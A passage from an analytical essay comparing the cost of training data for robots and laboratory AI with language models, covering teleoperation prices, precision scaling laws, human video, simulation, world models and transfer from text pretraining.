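Some of the lost time comes from rules about which data to keep. At another Chinese centre, in Shandong, a failed take doesn't count towards the operator's daily quota. Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues argue in *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) that a failure can be valuable if the record shows what went wrong and why. Keeping such failures would lower the cost of a usable hour, at least for training methods that can learn from them.

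The harder limit is that each robot needs its own operator. AgiBot assigns at least one person to each machine, and some tasks need a second person to reset the scene. The Shandong centre has 33 operators for 31 robots. An operator can steer only one robot at a time, whereas a programming task written by one engineer can support thousands of simultaneous attempts.

Filming people at work requires no robot. Yang (2026) reports for CNN, in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, that the California company Micro1 collects more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people who wear cameras while doing household tasks. Another supplier told her that only about half of its footage is usable. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who puts the cost of filming at about 100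 yuan an hour and preparation at 500 to 700 yuan. If those figures are typical, an hour of fully prepared video costs about as much as an hour of teleoperated data sells for in China, although raw video is far cheaper.

### A laboratory experiment

Laboratory work is more expensive still. Kourabi and Patel write that one biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and that many take days.

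They describe a recent test in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory. The model proposed changes to an experimental procedure, a basic robotic system carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round without human involvement. This is close to reinforcement learning on a computer, except that every attempt used materials and equipment. The cost range is for biology experiments in general, so this system's costs may have been lower or higher.

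A group of 64 experiments at $500 each costs $32,000, while the computation for 64 coding attempts of 100,000 tokens each costs $96. A laboratory can narrow this difference by running many small reactions on one plate, which spreads the labour and machine time across them. It has much less control over how long a reaction takes or how fast cells grow. If each round takes a day and its design depends on the previous round's results, 100 rounds take more than three months, however many experiments each round includes.

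In laboratory research, a and v in the cost formula are almost the same expense, because running the experiment is how the laboratory checks the idea. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* notes that scientific papers rarely record the failed attempts and changes of plan that led to a result, so a model can't learn much about that process from them.

Several companies are trying to increase the number of experiments that can be run. Periodic Labs is building a large materials laboratory whose results will train its models, and Medra plans a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots. Kourabi and Patel expect automation to make results more consistent and each round of experiments faster, but point out that engineers have been trying to automate laboratories for decades.

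### Buying 100,000 years of robot data

Goldberg's gap of 100,000 years is 876 million hours. A robot recording 20 hours a day would produce 7,300 hours a year, so 120,000 robots could close the gap in one year. The total cost depends on which figure one uses for the cost per hour.

| Basis for the estimate | Cost per hour | Cost of 876 million hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling price in China | $70–$140 | $63–$125 billion |
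| It Can Think's estimate for a large fleet | about $137 | $120 billion |
| Cost at AgiBot's average output | $570–$690 | $500–$600 billion |
| Encord's highest price | $1,000 | $876 billion |

The second row comes from *It Can Think*, which guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year and collecting varied data would be a billion-dollar project. That is $1 million per robot, or $137 an hour if each robot runs 20 hours a day.

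Large technology companies already spend on this scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. The two lower estimates are between 9 and 17 percent of that. Robot companies now spend far less on data, more than $100 million a year according to MIT Technology Review, as cited in The Insider's Russian-language article *Работники из Нигерии и Индии снимают себя за домашними делами*.

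Finding enough robots and operators would be harder than finding the money. The figure of 120,000 robots assumes 20 hours of usable data a day from each, but AgiBot's busy station produced 36 minutes a day. At that rate, the project would need four million robots and six to eight million full-time operators. At the centre's average rate, it would need about 22 million robots. Leju, the Chinese company whose robot price the newsletter uses, sold 577 of its main humanoid model in 2025. Figure AI aims to build 12,000 robots a year, and Tesla has plans to build a million a year, which the Los Angeles Times calls "unbelievable".

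A smaller target might be enough. The executive who runs AgiBot's data collection estimates that a robot model with general abilities comparable to those of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, would need about 100 million hours of data. At Chinese prices, that would cost $7 billion to $14 billion. A Micro1 executive told Yang that the industry probably needs billions of hours of video. Both men work for companies that supply such data, and neither estimate comes from an experiment.

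### Repetition and variety

These totals count every hour of robot data equally. An operator who pours the same coffee hundreds of times adds many hours but little variety. Operators can fill a data centre's quota most efficiently by repeating a task without changing the scene. At the Shandong centre, they repeat one sequence more than 1,000 times.

Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem in surveys, where people from one household tend to give similar answers:

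n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of recordings from one scene, ρ is the correlation between them, and n_eff is the number of unrelated recordings that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 recordings of one scene are worth about 10 unrelated ones, while ten recordings from each of 100 scenes are worth about 526. The formula strictly applies to estimating an average, so it is only an illustration for robot learning.

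It also shows why the cheapest recordings can be a bad purchase. Suppose a recording costs $3 and a new scene costs $300 to set up. The 1,000 recordings of one scene cost $3,300, or $333 per effective recording. Spreading them across 100 scenes costs $33,000, but only $63 per effective recording. A supplier who quotes a price per hour has little reason to use many scenes unless the buyer insists.

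Programming tasks have the same problem, since 320 attempts at one task are less informative than one attempt at each of 320 different tasks. Erdil and colleagues similarly warn that automatically generated tasks lack diversity. But variety costs less in programming, because software developers have already left behind millions of different bugs, each in its own setting, while a robotics company has to furnish another kitchen or get permission to use one.

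The quality of the operator's movements matters too. The Robot Report notes that operators can't feel what the robot touches or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same.

### The cost of precision

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how much data a robot needs for more exact work. They used a simulated arm and a standard method that imitates demonstrations. In one task, the arm had to insert a square peg into a hole, and the researchers varied the clearance between the two from 10 millimetres down to 4. They fitted this law to the results:

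log₂(demonstrations) = m/(P − c) + k

P is the clearance, and c is the smallest clearance the system could ever handle. The constants m and k depend on the required success rate. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and the number of demonstrations grows even faster because the fraction is an exponent. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm, but its two sets of fitted constants agree only if the base is 2.

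With the published constants, and c at 2.35 millimetres, the law gives these requirements:

| Clearance | For 50% success | For 90% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mm | about 430 demonstrations | about 2,300 |
| 7 mm | about 710 | about 12,000 |
| 5 mm | about 1,900 | about 305,000 |
| 4 mm | about 7,300 | about 29 million |

At $3 a demonstration, reaching 90 percent success would cost about $7,000 with a clearance of 10 millimetres, $900,000 with 5 millimetres and $86 million with 4. The last two figures extrapolate far beyond the training sets listed in the paper, which have 200 to 2,000 demonstrations.

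Spending $86 million to insert a peg would be unreasonable, and the experiments suggest cheaper options. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, so a well-placed camera may help more than a very large number of extra demonstrations. Better demonstrations also helped. The original ones included a pause at the hole for two small corrections, which gave the robot ambiguous examples to copy. When the researchers replaced them with direct insertions and kept only those that succeeded, c fell to 1.27 millimetres. This supports The Robot Report's complaint about hesitant operators.

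Conventional engineering is another option, since factories have long achieved high precision without training data by using exact mathematical models of the robot and its parts. The law may also differ on real machines or with reinforcement learning, neither of which Xu and colleagues tested. Still, it shows that total hours of data are a poor guide to what a robot will be able to do, because the same 2,300 demonstrations could be plenty for a loose fit and almost useless for a tight one.

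### Robot models use about 1 percent of frontier computation

If physical data is hard to obtain, robot developers should have less use for large amounts of computation. Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation, meaning tasks done with arms and hands, typically used about 1 percent as much training computation as frontier models in other fields. Its researchers estimated the computation used to train 26 manipulation models, fitted a trend to the 14 leading ones and compared it with the trend for frontier models as of August 2025.

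That comparison overstates the computation used for robot-specific training, because many robot models start from a vision-language model and Epoch AI includes the computation that went into it. Epoch AI separated out the robot-specific training for ten models, and the largest amount was about 10^23 operations. Grok 4 used an estimated 5×10^26, or 5,000 times as many.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of data is a key constraint on robot models. Many of the best manipulation models come from companies that also train much larger models, so these companies could presumably afford more computation if it helped. But this part of the argument relies on correspondence with robotics experts and public commentary. Epoch AI also says that hardware may hold robot models back.

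By a rough calculation, the small amount of robot data could account for the whole gap, if the usual rule for text also applies to robots. LingBot-VA, the robot model discussed earlier, was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule calls for 20 tokens per parameter, so that much data suits a model with 70 billion parameters. Training such a model, at six operations per parameter per token, would take about 5.9×10^23 operations, which is 0.1 percent of Grok 4's total. To use as much computation as Grok 4 on the same tokens, the robot model would need about 60 trillion parameters.

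The same calculation suggests that data is not the only limit. Robot models are much smaller than 70 billion parameters. Physical Intelligence, for example, built π0 on a model with 3 billion, and training a model of that size on 1.4 trillion tokens takes only 2.5×10^22 operations. Robot models are probably small partly because a robot has to choose its next movement many times a second, often with a limited onboard computer. Companies may also expect to earn less from robots than from chatbots. More data alone might therefore lead to somewhat longer training runs, but not to runs as large as those in language.

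Epoch AI's figures leave out many models whose training computation was too uncertain to estimate, including Google's Gemini Robotics. They also exclude the computation used to produce training data, and one of the NVIDIA models that generated such data used about 3×10^24 operations, more than any robot model in the set. A stronger test would be to increase the data while holding computation fixed, then increase computation while holding the data fixed, and compare how much the robot improves in each case.

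### Where the costs are alike

| Domain | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt | Can software copy the attempt? | Main limit on growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming with automatic tests | about $5–$11 | minutes to hours | yes, thousands at once | good tasks and computation |
| Office work judged by an expert | about $30 or more | the model's time plus the expert's | the work, but not the expert's judgment | experts and quality control |
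| Teleoperated tabletop task | about $1–$5, plus the station | 1.5–3 minutes, including the reset | no | operators, robots and varied scenes |
| Biology experiment | hundreds to thousands of dollars | hours to days | no | laboratory capacity and waiting time |

Costs per attempt support the convergence view more than one might expect. A simple robot demonstration costs about as much as a coding attempt, and both cost less than an attempt that a lawyer or an accountant has to read. In each case, the developer also has to pay people to invent varied tasks and check the results.

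Per hour, new data is still far cheaper in language than in the physical world, even after the free text has run out. In Goldberg's unit, reading time, a coding attempt of 100,000 tokens lasts about 5.4 hours and one of 500,000 tokens lasts about 27. The coding attempts therefore cost between 40 and 86 cents an hour, while robot data sells for $70 to $1,000 an hour, or roughly 80 to 2,500 times as much. Reading time is a poor measure of information, but it is the unit used for the 100,000-year gap.

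Software also has an advantage whenever a developer trains a new model. Reinforcement learning needs fresh attempts from the model in training, because old attempts show what an earlier model did. A software company can run its existing tasks again as soon as it has the chips. A robotics company can reuse its recordings for imitation, but for fresh attempts it has to set up the scenes and run the robots again. If it wants ten times as many attempts next month, it needs roughly ten times as many robots, and people to look after them.

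## Can video, simulation and world models give robots a cheap supply of data?

Roboticists are turning to video of people, simulators that calculate how a robot would move, and world models, which learn to predict what will happen next, usually as video, so that they don't have to record every movement on a real robot. If these methods supplied what a robot needs to know, language's lead in quantity of data would matter much less.

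### An inventory of robot data and video

Physical domains do have a largely unused stock of data in video. Goldberg's 35,000 years of YouTube is about 307 million hours, a quarter of the reading time he attributes to Qwen. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) assembled a million hours of video of people handling objects, using tools and moving around, taken from web crawls, existing datasets and new recordings. That is 0.3 percent of Goldberg's total, although its filters would reject a lot of YouTube because it is blurred, static or shows too little physical activity.

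Many robotics groups prefer first-person video, filmed from a camera on the worker's head, because it shows the hands from roughly where a humanoid robot's cameras would be. People rarely film their chores this way unless somebody asks them to. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 14,019 people, supplied by the data company Mecka. *EgoDex* (2025) has fewer hours of video but more precise data, tracking the position of every finger joint in 338,000 demonstrations of 194 tabletop tasks. Like robot data, first-person video therefore mostly has to be newly recorded rather than gathered from an existing stock, but thousands of people can record it at once without a robot.

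Open robot data remains scarce. *UniWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined six open collections of real-robot recordings into about 3,360 hours, and took another 1,600 hours from the simulated dataset InternData-A1. Companies claim far more. The start-up Generalist said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours for its GEN-0 model, though these came from handheld grippers, like Xiaomi's. Such a gripper records how its own fingers moved, so the data is more useful to a robot than video of a bare hand. However, no motor produced the movement.

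The largest reported dataset is from Dyna Robotics (2026), which says it trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video. *DreamDojo*, a world model for robots, used 44,000 hours, and NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used about half as many to train a robot controller.

| Data | Hours | Kind | Basis for the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six open collections, as used by Chen and colleagues | about 3,360 | real robots | open data |
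| LingBot-VLA | 20,000 | real robots | developer's total, cited by Deng and Zhou |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 100,000 | handheld grippers | company claim |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | handheld grippers | company claim |
| *EgoDex* | 829 | first-person video with hand tracking | open data |
| Ego4D | about 3,670 | first-person video | open data |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 | first-person video | research paper |
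| Mecka's recordings | 30,000 | first-person video | research paper |
| *DreamDojo* | 44,000 | first-person video | research paper |
| HumanNet | 1 million | first- and third-person video | research paper |
| DYNA-2 | over 1 million | first-person video | company claim |

These totals overlap, so adding them up would count some recordings twice. NVIDIA's 20,854 hours, for instance, include all of EgoDex. *LDA-1B* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports over 30,000 hours from mixed sources, a figure that fits neither half of the table.

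Counting DYNA-2's million hours as robot data would cut Goldberg's ratio from 120,000 to 1,200. Whether they should count depends on how much of what human hands do transfers to robots.

### From a hand to a robot's joints

To make up for the missing motor commands, researchers estimate an action for each moment of a video. At NVIDIA, Zheng and colleagues first used software that works out how the camera moved through the room. A second program located 21 points on each hand. Together these give W_t, the wrist's position and orientation in the room at time t, and the training data store the wrist's movement as

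ΔW_t = W_0⁻¹ W_t

where W_0 is the pose at the start of a short sequence. This describes the movement relative to where the hand began, so it no longer matters where the person stood or which way they turned their head. A robot's wrist movements fit the same format.

Fingers are harder, because robot hands have different proportions and joints. An optimisation program searches for the joint angles that make a 22-joint robot hand best match the 21 points, within each joint's limits. These angles are a guess at what the robot would have done in the person's place. Zheng and colleagues then trained a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot controller built on a model pretrained on images and text, to predict these movements from the image and a written instruction. The VLA also has an input for the robot's current joint angles, which human recordings can't supply, so they filled it with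 a learned placeholder.

The second stage used recordings of people and robots doing similar tasks at a table with the same camera arrangement. It covered 344 tasks, with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. In the last stage, the controller trained on robot demonstrations, usually 100, of the task it would have to perform.

The finger estimates mattered a great deal. When pretraining included only the wrist, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small errors in them led to implausible finger poses and made the robot lose its grip.

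Models that had gone through both earlier stages scored 0.88 out of 1 on folding a shirt with a single robot demonstration and 100 matching human recordings. They scored 0.55 on unscrewing bottle caps, with one demonstration per bottle. Models that had skipped either stage failed. Human video therefore let the models learn much more from a few hours of robot data, but the robot data was still necessary.

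### What more video buys

Several groups have fitted curves to the error that remains after training on D hours of data. They measure error in different units, so the constants can't be compared between rows.

| Study | Range of data | Fitted prediction error | Performance over the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | 0.024 − 0.003 ln D (R² = 0.998) | 0.30 to 0.71 completion score, real robot |
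| *Motus2* | 2,000 to 20,000 hours of human video from paired cameras | 0.101 − 0.005 ln D | the fit concerns prediction only |
| Chen and colleagues | 250 to 5,000 robot hours, with and without human video | 0.03205 − 0.00302 ln D (R² = 0.983) | 35% to 67% success, simulated robot |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1 million hours of human video | none | 20% to 53% score, robot arms |

In each formula, every tenfold increase in data lowers the error by the same amount. For *Motus2* (2026), going from 2,000 to 20,000 hours lowers the error by 18 percent, from 0.063 to about 0.051.

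Zheng and colleagues give D in hours, but their formula would then predict a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. Even then, an error that falls linearly with ln D must eventually reach zero, and the one fitted by Chen and colleagues does so at about 41,000 hours. In the scaling law for text, the error instead levels off above zero. A handful of points over a twentyfold range isn't enough to tell which shape is right, so these fits are little help in predicting the error at 100 million hours.

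Each extra hour of data lowers the error less as the dataset grows. Zheng and colleagues report "no evidence of diminishing returns", but on their curve, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours lowers the error only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, despite adding ten times as many hours.

Their robot result is still the strongest of the group. They tested each model on five real tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe, and the average score rose at every step. The score gives credit for partial success, so a robot that grips a bottle and turns the cap three times gets 0.6 without removing it. A score of 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71 percent of its tasks. Chen and colleagues say the error they measure tracks real-world performance, but the success rates in their scaling test came from a simulator. On four sets of real tasks, their finished model succeeded 67.5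 percent of the time, 13.1 percentage points more than Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The two models differ in design as well as in data, so the comparison can't show how much the data contributed.

*A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a newsletter post on DYNA-2, covers a much wider range of video hours. After some training on robot data, the model's score on 14 tasks rose from 20 percent to 28, 45 and then 53 percent with each tenfold increase in human video. Dyna Robotics describes this as smooth and predictable improvement without plateaus. But the gains were uneven, at 8, 17 and 8 points, and one task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours before jumping to 90 percent. Dyna ran and scored the tests itself and has not released the model or the data. If the average gain of 11 points per tenfold increase continued, reaching 90 percent would take more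 than 2 billion hours of video, about seven times Goldberg's estimate for all of YouTube.

Training on human video can also make robots perform worse. Chen and colleagues found that adding it lowered success rates when they had less than about 1,000 hours of robot data and raised them when they had more. They suspect that a model with little robot data can't reconcile the differences in how people and robots look and move. A newcomer to robotics may therefore benefit less from human video than a company that already has a lot of robot data.

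Deng and Zhou's results suggest that roughly ten hours of first-person human video can replace one hour of robot data. They trained one copy of a vision-language model on 1,000 hours of the video and another on 100 hours of robot data, then gave both the same 34 hours of robot demonstrations. The copy trained on video predicted the robot's movements about as well as the other, and slightly better on several of the five groups of tasks. They call human video a cost-effective substitute, but at that ratio and the Chinese prices given earlier, fully prepared video would cost at least six times as much as the robot data it replaced. The substitution saves money only if the video is nearly free, as web video is, and software does almost all the preparation. The test also measured only prediction error and didn't require a robot to complete a task.

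### Forces that no camera records

Suppose a person slides a box across a table at a steady speed. The push has to equal the friction,

F = μmg

where μ is the friction coefficient, m is the mass and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ at 0.4, a box of 1 kilogram needs 3.9 newtons and a box of 10 kilograms needs 39. The two videos could look identical. A controller that pushes harder whenever the arm falls behind would cope with either box, but the same habit would crush a ripe peach.

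Dong and colleagues add that the hand hides the part of the object it touches, so the contact is out of the camera's view. Better hand tracking doesn't solve this. The motion-capture gloves in NVIDIA's second stage recorded where the fingers were but not how hard they pressed. People adjust their grip by touch, and a model that learns from video has data on the adjusted movement but not on the sensation that prompted it.

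### Why simulation works better for legs than for hands

A simulator can supply the missing forces because it calculates them. The developer describes the robot as a set of parts with known masses, joints and motors, and places it in a scene. At each step, usually a few thousandths of a second, the program adds up the forces from motors, gravity and contact, and updates every position and speed:

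x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t; θ)

Here x is the state of the robot and the scene, u is the command to the motors, and θ stands for physical constants such as mass and friction. Another program scores the attempt, for example by distance covered without falling, and reinforcement learning uses the score to adjust the controller. The simulator can then reset the scene without manual work.

Nobody knows the real θ exactly, and f omits some effects, such as wear in the gears. A controller trained in simulation can exploit these errors and then fail on the real machine. This drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap. The usual remedy, domain randomisation, draws new values of θ for every attempt, so the controller has to work across a range of frictions and masses that the developer hopes includes the real ones.

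Simulation works very well for teaching robots to walk. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot, ANYmal, on a single graphics processor. Twenty minutes of training produced a controller for uneven ground that also worked on the real robot. The following year Takahiro Miki and colleagues took an ANYmal on a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike using a controller trained in simulation. The robot finished in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggested for a person.

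Walking suits simulation because most of what the simulator has to model is the robot itself, whose dimensions and masses the manufacturer knows. Contact happens mainly at the feet, and the robot can correct a small error in one step at the next. Developers can also generate slopes and stairs by formula.

Handling objects leaves less room for error. To hold a 1-kilogram object between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where μ is the coefficient of friction. That is 9.8 newtons if μ is 0.5 and 16.3 if μ is 0.3, so a controller that has learned to press with 12 newtons would hold the object in the first case and drop it in the second. Soft objects add another difficulty because they take many more numbers to describe. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid mug, while a towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500. Dong and colleagues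 cite studies in which simulated contact, friction and deformation stayed inaccurate even after researchers had fitted the simulator's contact settings to real measurements.

OpenAI ran into these limits in 2019, when it trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. A conventional program chose the moves, so the learned controller only had to carry them out. The controller practised with this one object for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, more than a tenth of Goldberg's gap. The real hand then completed 60 percent of moderately scrambled cubes and 20 percent of the hardest ones, which was impressive for its time but well short of human dexterity.

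Simulated data for manipulation has improved since then. InternData-A1 (Tian et al., 2025) reports that a VLA pretrained entirely on its simulated data matched Physical Intelligence's π0, which had learned from a large private collection of real recordings. Both models received further training on the test tasks before the comparison. Simulated data may therefore be useful for pretraining robot models, as text is for language models, even where simulation can't yet produce a finished controller.

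Cluttered homes would remain a problem even with accurate physics, because somebody has to put a home's variety into a simulator before a robot can practise with it. Chen and colleagues list the results of many robot models on 50 tasks in the same simulator, first in tidy scenes like those in training, and then with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and table heights. FastWAM's score fell from 70.2 to 1.2 percent, π0.5's from 70.7 to 46.0, and their own model's from 75.1 to 68.3. Varied pretraining evidently helps to make up for what the simulator leaves out.

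Language developers can use simulators too. *Sim2Reason* (2026) uses a physics simulator to produce training data for a language model. Such a program could, for example, give two carts random masses and speeds, calculate their collision and turn the result into a question with a known answer. These questions mostly avoid the sim-to-real gap because written physics problems, like simulators, usually assume exact masses and ideal surfaces. Simulators are at their worst on the physics a household robot needs, but they handle this idealized physics best, so language developers can generate data about it with computation alone.

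### Generating trajectories with a world model

A world model replaces hand-written physics with a network trained on video. To produce robot data, developers take a model already trained on a lot of video and train it further on recordings of the robot they want to control. They give it a starting image and either a series of actions or a written instruction, and it generates a video of what follows. If they gave it only an instruction, a second network, trained on real recordings, infers the motor commands that lead from one frame to the next. Developers then discard videos in which objects warp or the robot does the wrong thing, and train the controller on the rest.

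In *DreamGen* (2025), Joel Jang and colleagues at NVIDIA measured how much generated video helps real robots. Their teleoperated recordings showed a humanoid only picking objects up and putting them down. They generated videos of the same robot doing other things and trained its controller on them. Average success on new behaviours rose from 11.2 to 43.2 percent in a familiar setting, and from 0 to 28.5 percent in unfamiliar ones. The video model had learned from other video what such behaviours look like, and training on its output transferred some of that knowledge to the controller.

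This supply is cheaper than teleoperation only if generating video is cheap. For its GR00T N1 model, also from 2025, NVIDIA expanded 88 hours of teleoperated recordings into 827 hours of generated video. This took about 105,000 GPU-hours, or 127 for each hour of video. At an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, each generated hour cost about $127, roughly as much as a real one from a Chinese supplier. Video generation has probably become much cheaper since, and computing capacity is easier to expand than a workforce of operators.

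Accuracy is a harder problem. Dong and colleagues trained versions of Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's video world model, on 300 to 30,000 hours of first-person recordings. They gave each model a starting image and the person's movements, then measured how much the hands and objects in the generated video overlapped with those in the real one. Because of tracking errors, even a perfect video would score about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects. Their fitted curves level off at 0.80 for hands (86 percent of the maximum) and 0.565 for objects (63 percent). In one example, the hands were almost exactly right, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout.

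More video of the same kind would hardly help, because at 30,000 hours the model had already reached 93 percent of the fitted limit for objects. Quadrupling the model's size raised that limit by 0.034. At that rate, objects would need about six more quadruplings to catch up with hands, which means a model about 4,000 times the size of the larger one. Changing the training method helped a little more for the resources it took. Adding extra noise around moving objects, to keep the model from copying their appearance from nearby frames, raised the score at 30,000 hours from 0.527 to 0.546.

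These figures measure prediction, and *DreamGen* shows that controllers can benefit from imperfect videos, but the figures do raise doubts about the filtering step. In a simulated test with a humanoid, Dong and colleagues found that the outcome in their best model's generated video matched the outcome in the simulator 81 percent of the time. Suppose this rate held for successes and failures alike, and a controller succeeds at a hard task once in ten attempts. Of 1,000 generated attempts, the filter would accept 81 that would have succeeded and 171 that would have failed, so two thirds of the accepted data would be wrong. On an easy task with a 90 percent success rate, only about 3 percent would be wrong. The filter is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where robots most need new data.

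### Generated trajectories and rewritten text

Generating trajectories, like rewriting text, produces more data from existing data but adds no new observations. A thousand generated videos of a suitcase won't reveal its weight if no recording did. A simulator can compute consequences that appear in no recording, but it still depends on the constants someone entered.

Rewritten text is easier to check than generated video because software can compare it with its source and find errors such as a changed number. A generated trajectory has a source only for its first image. If the video shows a robot pushing a cup, no recording exists of how the cup would really have moved, so the final test needs a real cup. Errors also accumulate as the video continues. In the humanoid test, the overlap for objects fell from 0.82 at the second frame to 0.71 at the sixteenth, less than a second and a half later,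 while AgiBot's average recording lasts more than ten seconds.

In practice the contrast is less sharp. Comparing a rewrite with its source shows only whether they agree, and the source may be wrong. Developers also train a model on billions of rewrites and measure its loss rather than inspect each one. A roboticist can likewise train a controller on generated trajectories and try it on a robot. Zheng and colleagues ran about 20 trials per method for most of their tasks, which is far less work than recording thousands of demonstrations. Such trials show whether a dataset helped but not which of its trajectories were false, so improving the next batch is harder for a roboticist than for a developer who can compare documents on a computer.

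### Variety from many contributors

Multiplying an existing stock of robot data also does little for situations unlike any in it. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, argue that robotics lacks diversity of data more than volume. They say volume makes a robot reliable in the situations its data cover, and diversity determines which situations those are. A few paid teams can record only the situations they foresee, in places they can enter. More recording by the same teams adds new situations slowly, while each independent contributor can add some that the others would never have reached.

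A simple calculation shows why the number of contributors could matter. If each contributor has access to a random 1 percent of the situations a robot will meet, one contributor leaves 99 percent uncovered, however many hours they record. With K contributors, the uncovered share is 0.99^K, which is 37 percent for 100 people and 0.7 percent for 500. This result depends heavily on the situations being random. If most contributors film the same few chores, coverage stalls much earlier.

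Some evidence supports the general claim. Hu and colleagues, cited by Zheng and colleagues, found that robots coped better with new situations as the number of training environments and objects grew, while extra demonstrations with the same environments and objects soon stopped helping. But diversity can't restore information that the recording method leaves out. Mecka's recordings cover 1,106 types of scene and 32,051 tasks, and the world models that Dong and colleagues trained on them still got the objects wrong.

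Felix and Yanase accept that human video is cheap and diverse, but object that human hands and viewpoints differ from a robot's. They would rather have developers build applications on a shared, inexpensive robot, so that training data accumulates as a by-product, as text did on the web. They are developing such a robot, Origami, so they have a stake in the argument. When comparing data sources, they rate a developer community as low in cost and high in diversity, but these ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They also hypothesize that robots will succeed more often on unfamiliar tasks as the contributed data becomes more diverse, which has yet to be tested.

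On a smaller scale, users of SO-100, an open-source robot arm that costs under $1,000, have already shared enough recordings to pretrain a model called SmolVLA. Felix and Yanase point out that these recordings mostly reflect what researchers chose to study. Collecting a wider range would take many owners with practical reasons to use a robot every day. The first version of Origami has two small arms with simple grippers and stays in one place, so its owners would mainly record light work on a table.

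## Does what models learn from text carry over to robots and laboratories?

A robot controller that starts from a model trained on human writing might need fewer robot recordings. If so, the stock of text would also help in physical domains, and developers could express its value as the number of recordings it replaces. Researchers have measured this kind of data saving between English and computer code. For robots, they have mostly compared success rates with and without pretraining, which shows whether pretraining helps but not how many recordings it replaces.

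### Effective data transferred

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI measured how much Python code a model no longer needs to see if it has already trained on ordinary text. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python alone and others on text first. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after training on D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size that starts from nothing needs more Python to reach that loss. The extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, the results fitted this law:

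D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the law gives a D_T of about 142 million characters, or 475 times the amount of Python. The paper's graph shows a ratio of about 1,000 here, so the fit can be off by a factor of two in a single case. For a model the size of GPT-3 with almost no Python, the constants give 360 million characters, much closer to the paper's estimate of 370 million.

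Because α is small, ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about half, and the ratio in the example falls from 475 to 72. Pretraining therefore helps most where target data is scarcest, which would benefit robotics if the same law applied there. When half the pretraining data is code in other programming languages, the ratio in the original example rises from 475 to about 1,800. When Python was plentiful, some small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch.

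Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python, and warn that the law may not hold for other pairs of datasets or for reinforcement learning. English and Python are both strings of characters, so the model's job stays the same when it moves from one to the other. A robot controller has to produce movements, and its developer cares more about completed tasks than about loss. To fit the law for robots, researchers would have to train controllers of several sizes on several amounts of robot data, with and without pretraining, and measure how much more data the controllers without pretraining needed to match the others.

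*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers a different formula, which makes it clearer what a robot experiment would have to measure:

L = (G + A × p^(−α)) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of target data, and the other letters are fitted constants. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but leaves G alone, so G represents what only target data can teach. With unlimited pretraining, each piece of target data does the work of ((G + A)/G)^(1/β) pieces. (The paper's own solution for this multiplier has the fraction upside down.)

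Suppose β is 0.3. If A makes up nine tenths of A + G, pretraining can make each robot recording as useful as about 2,150 recordings without pretraining. If A makes up half, the figure is 10, and if it makes up a tenth, 1.4. Text could therefore replace nearly all the robot data or less than a third of it, depending on how much of a robot's skill can only come from robot data.

### How a text-and-image model controls an arm

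Most developers bring web knowledge into robots through a vision-language-action model (VLA). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, use about the simplest version. Software turns the camera image and the written instruction into tokens and adds one extra token at the end. The vision-language model processes the whole sequence much as it would a question about a picture. A small added network then takes the model's internal numbers at the extra token and converts them into the gripper's next few movements:

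movements = network(model(image, instruction, extra token))

Training on recorded demonstrations adjusts all the controller's parameters to reduce the squared error in the gripper's position and mistakes about whether it should be open or closed. The added network accounts for less than 1 percent of these parameters, so nearly all of them start with pretrained values.

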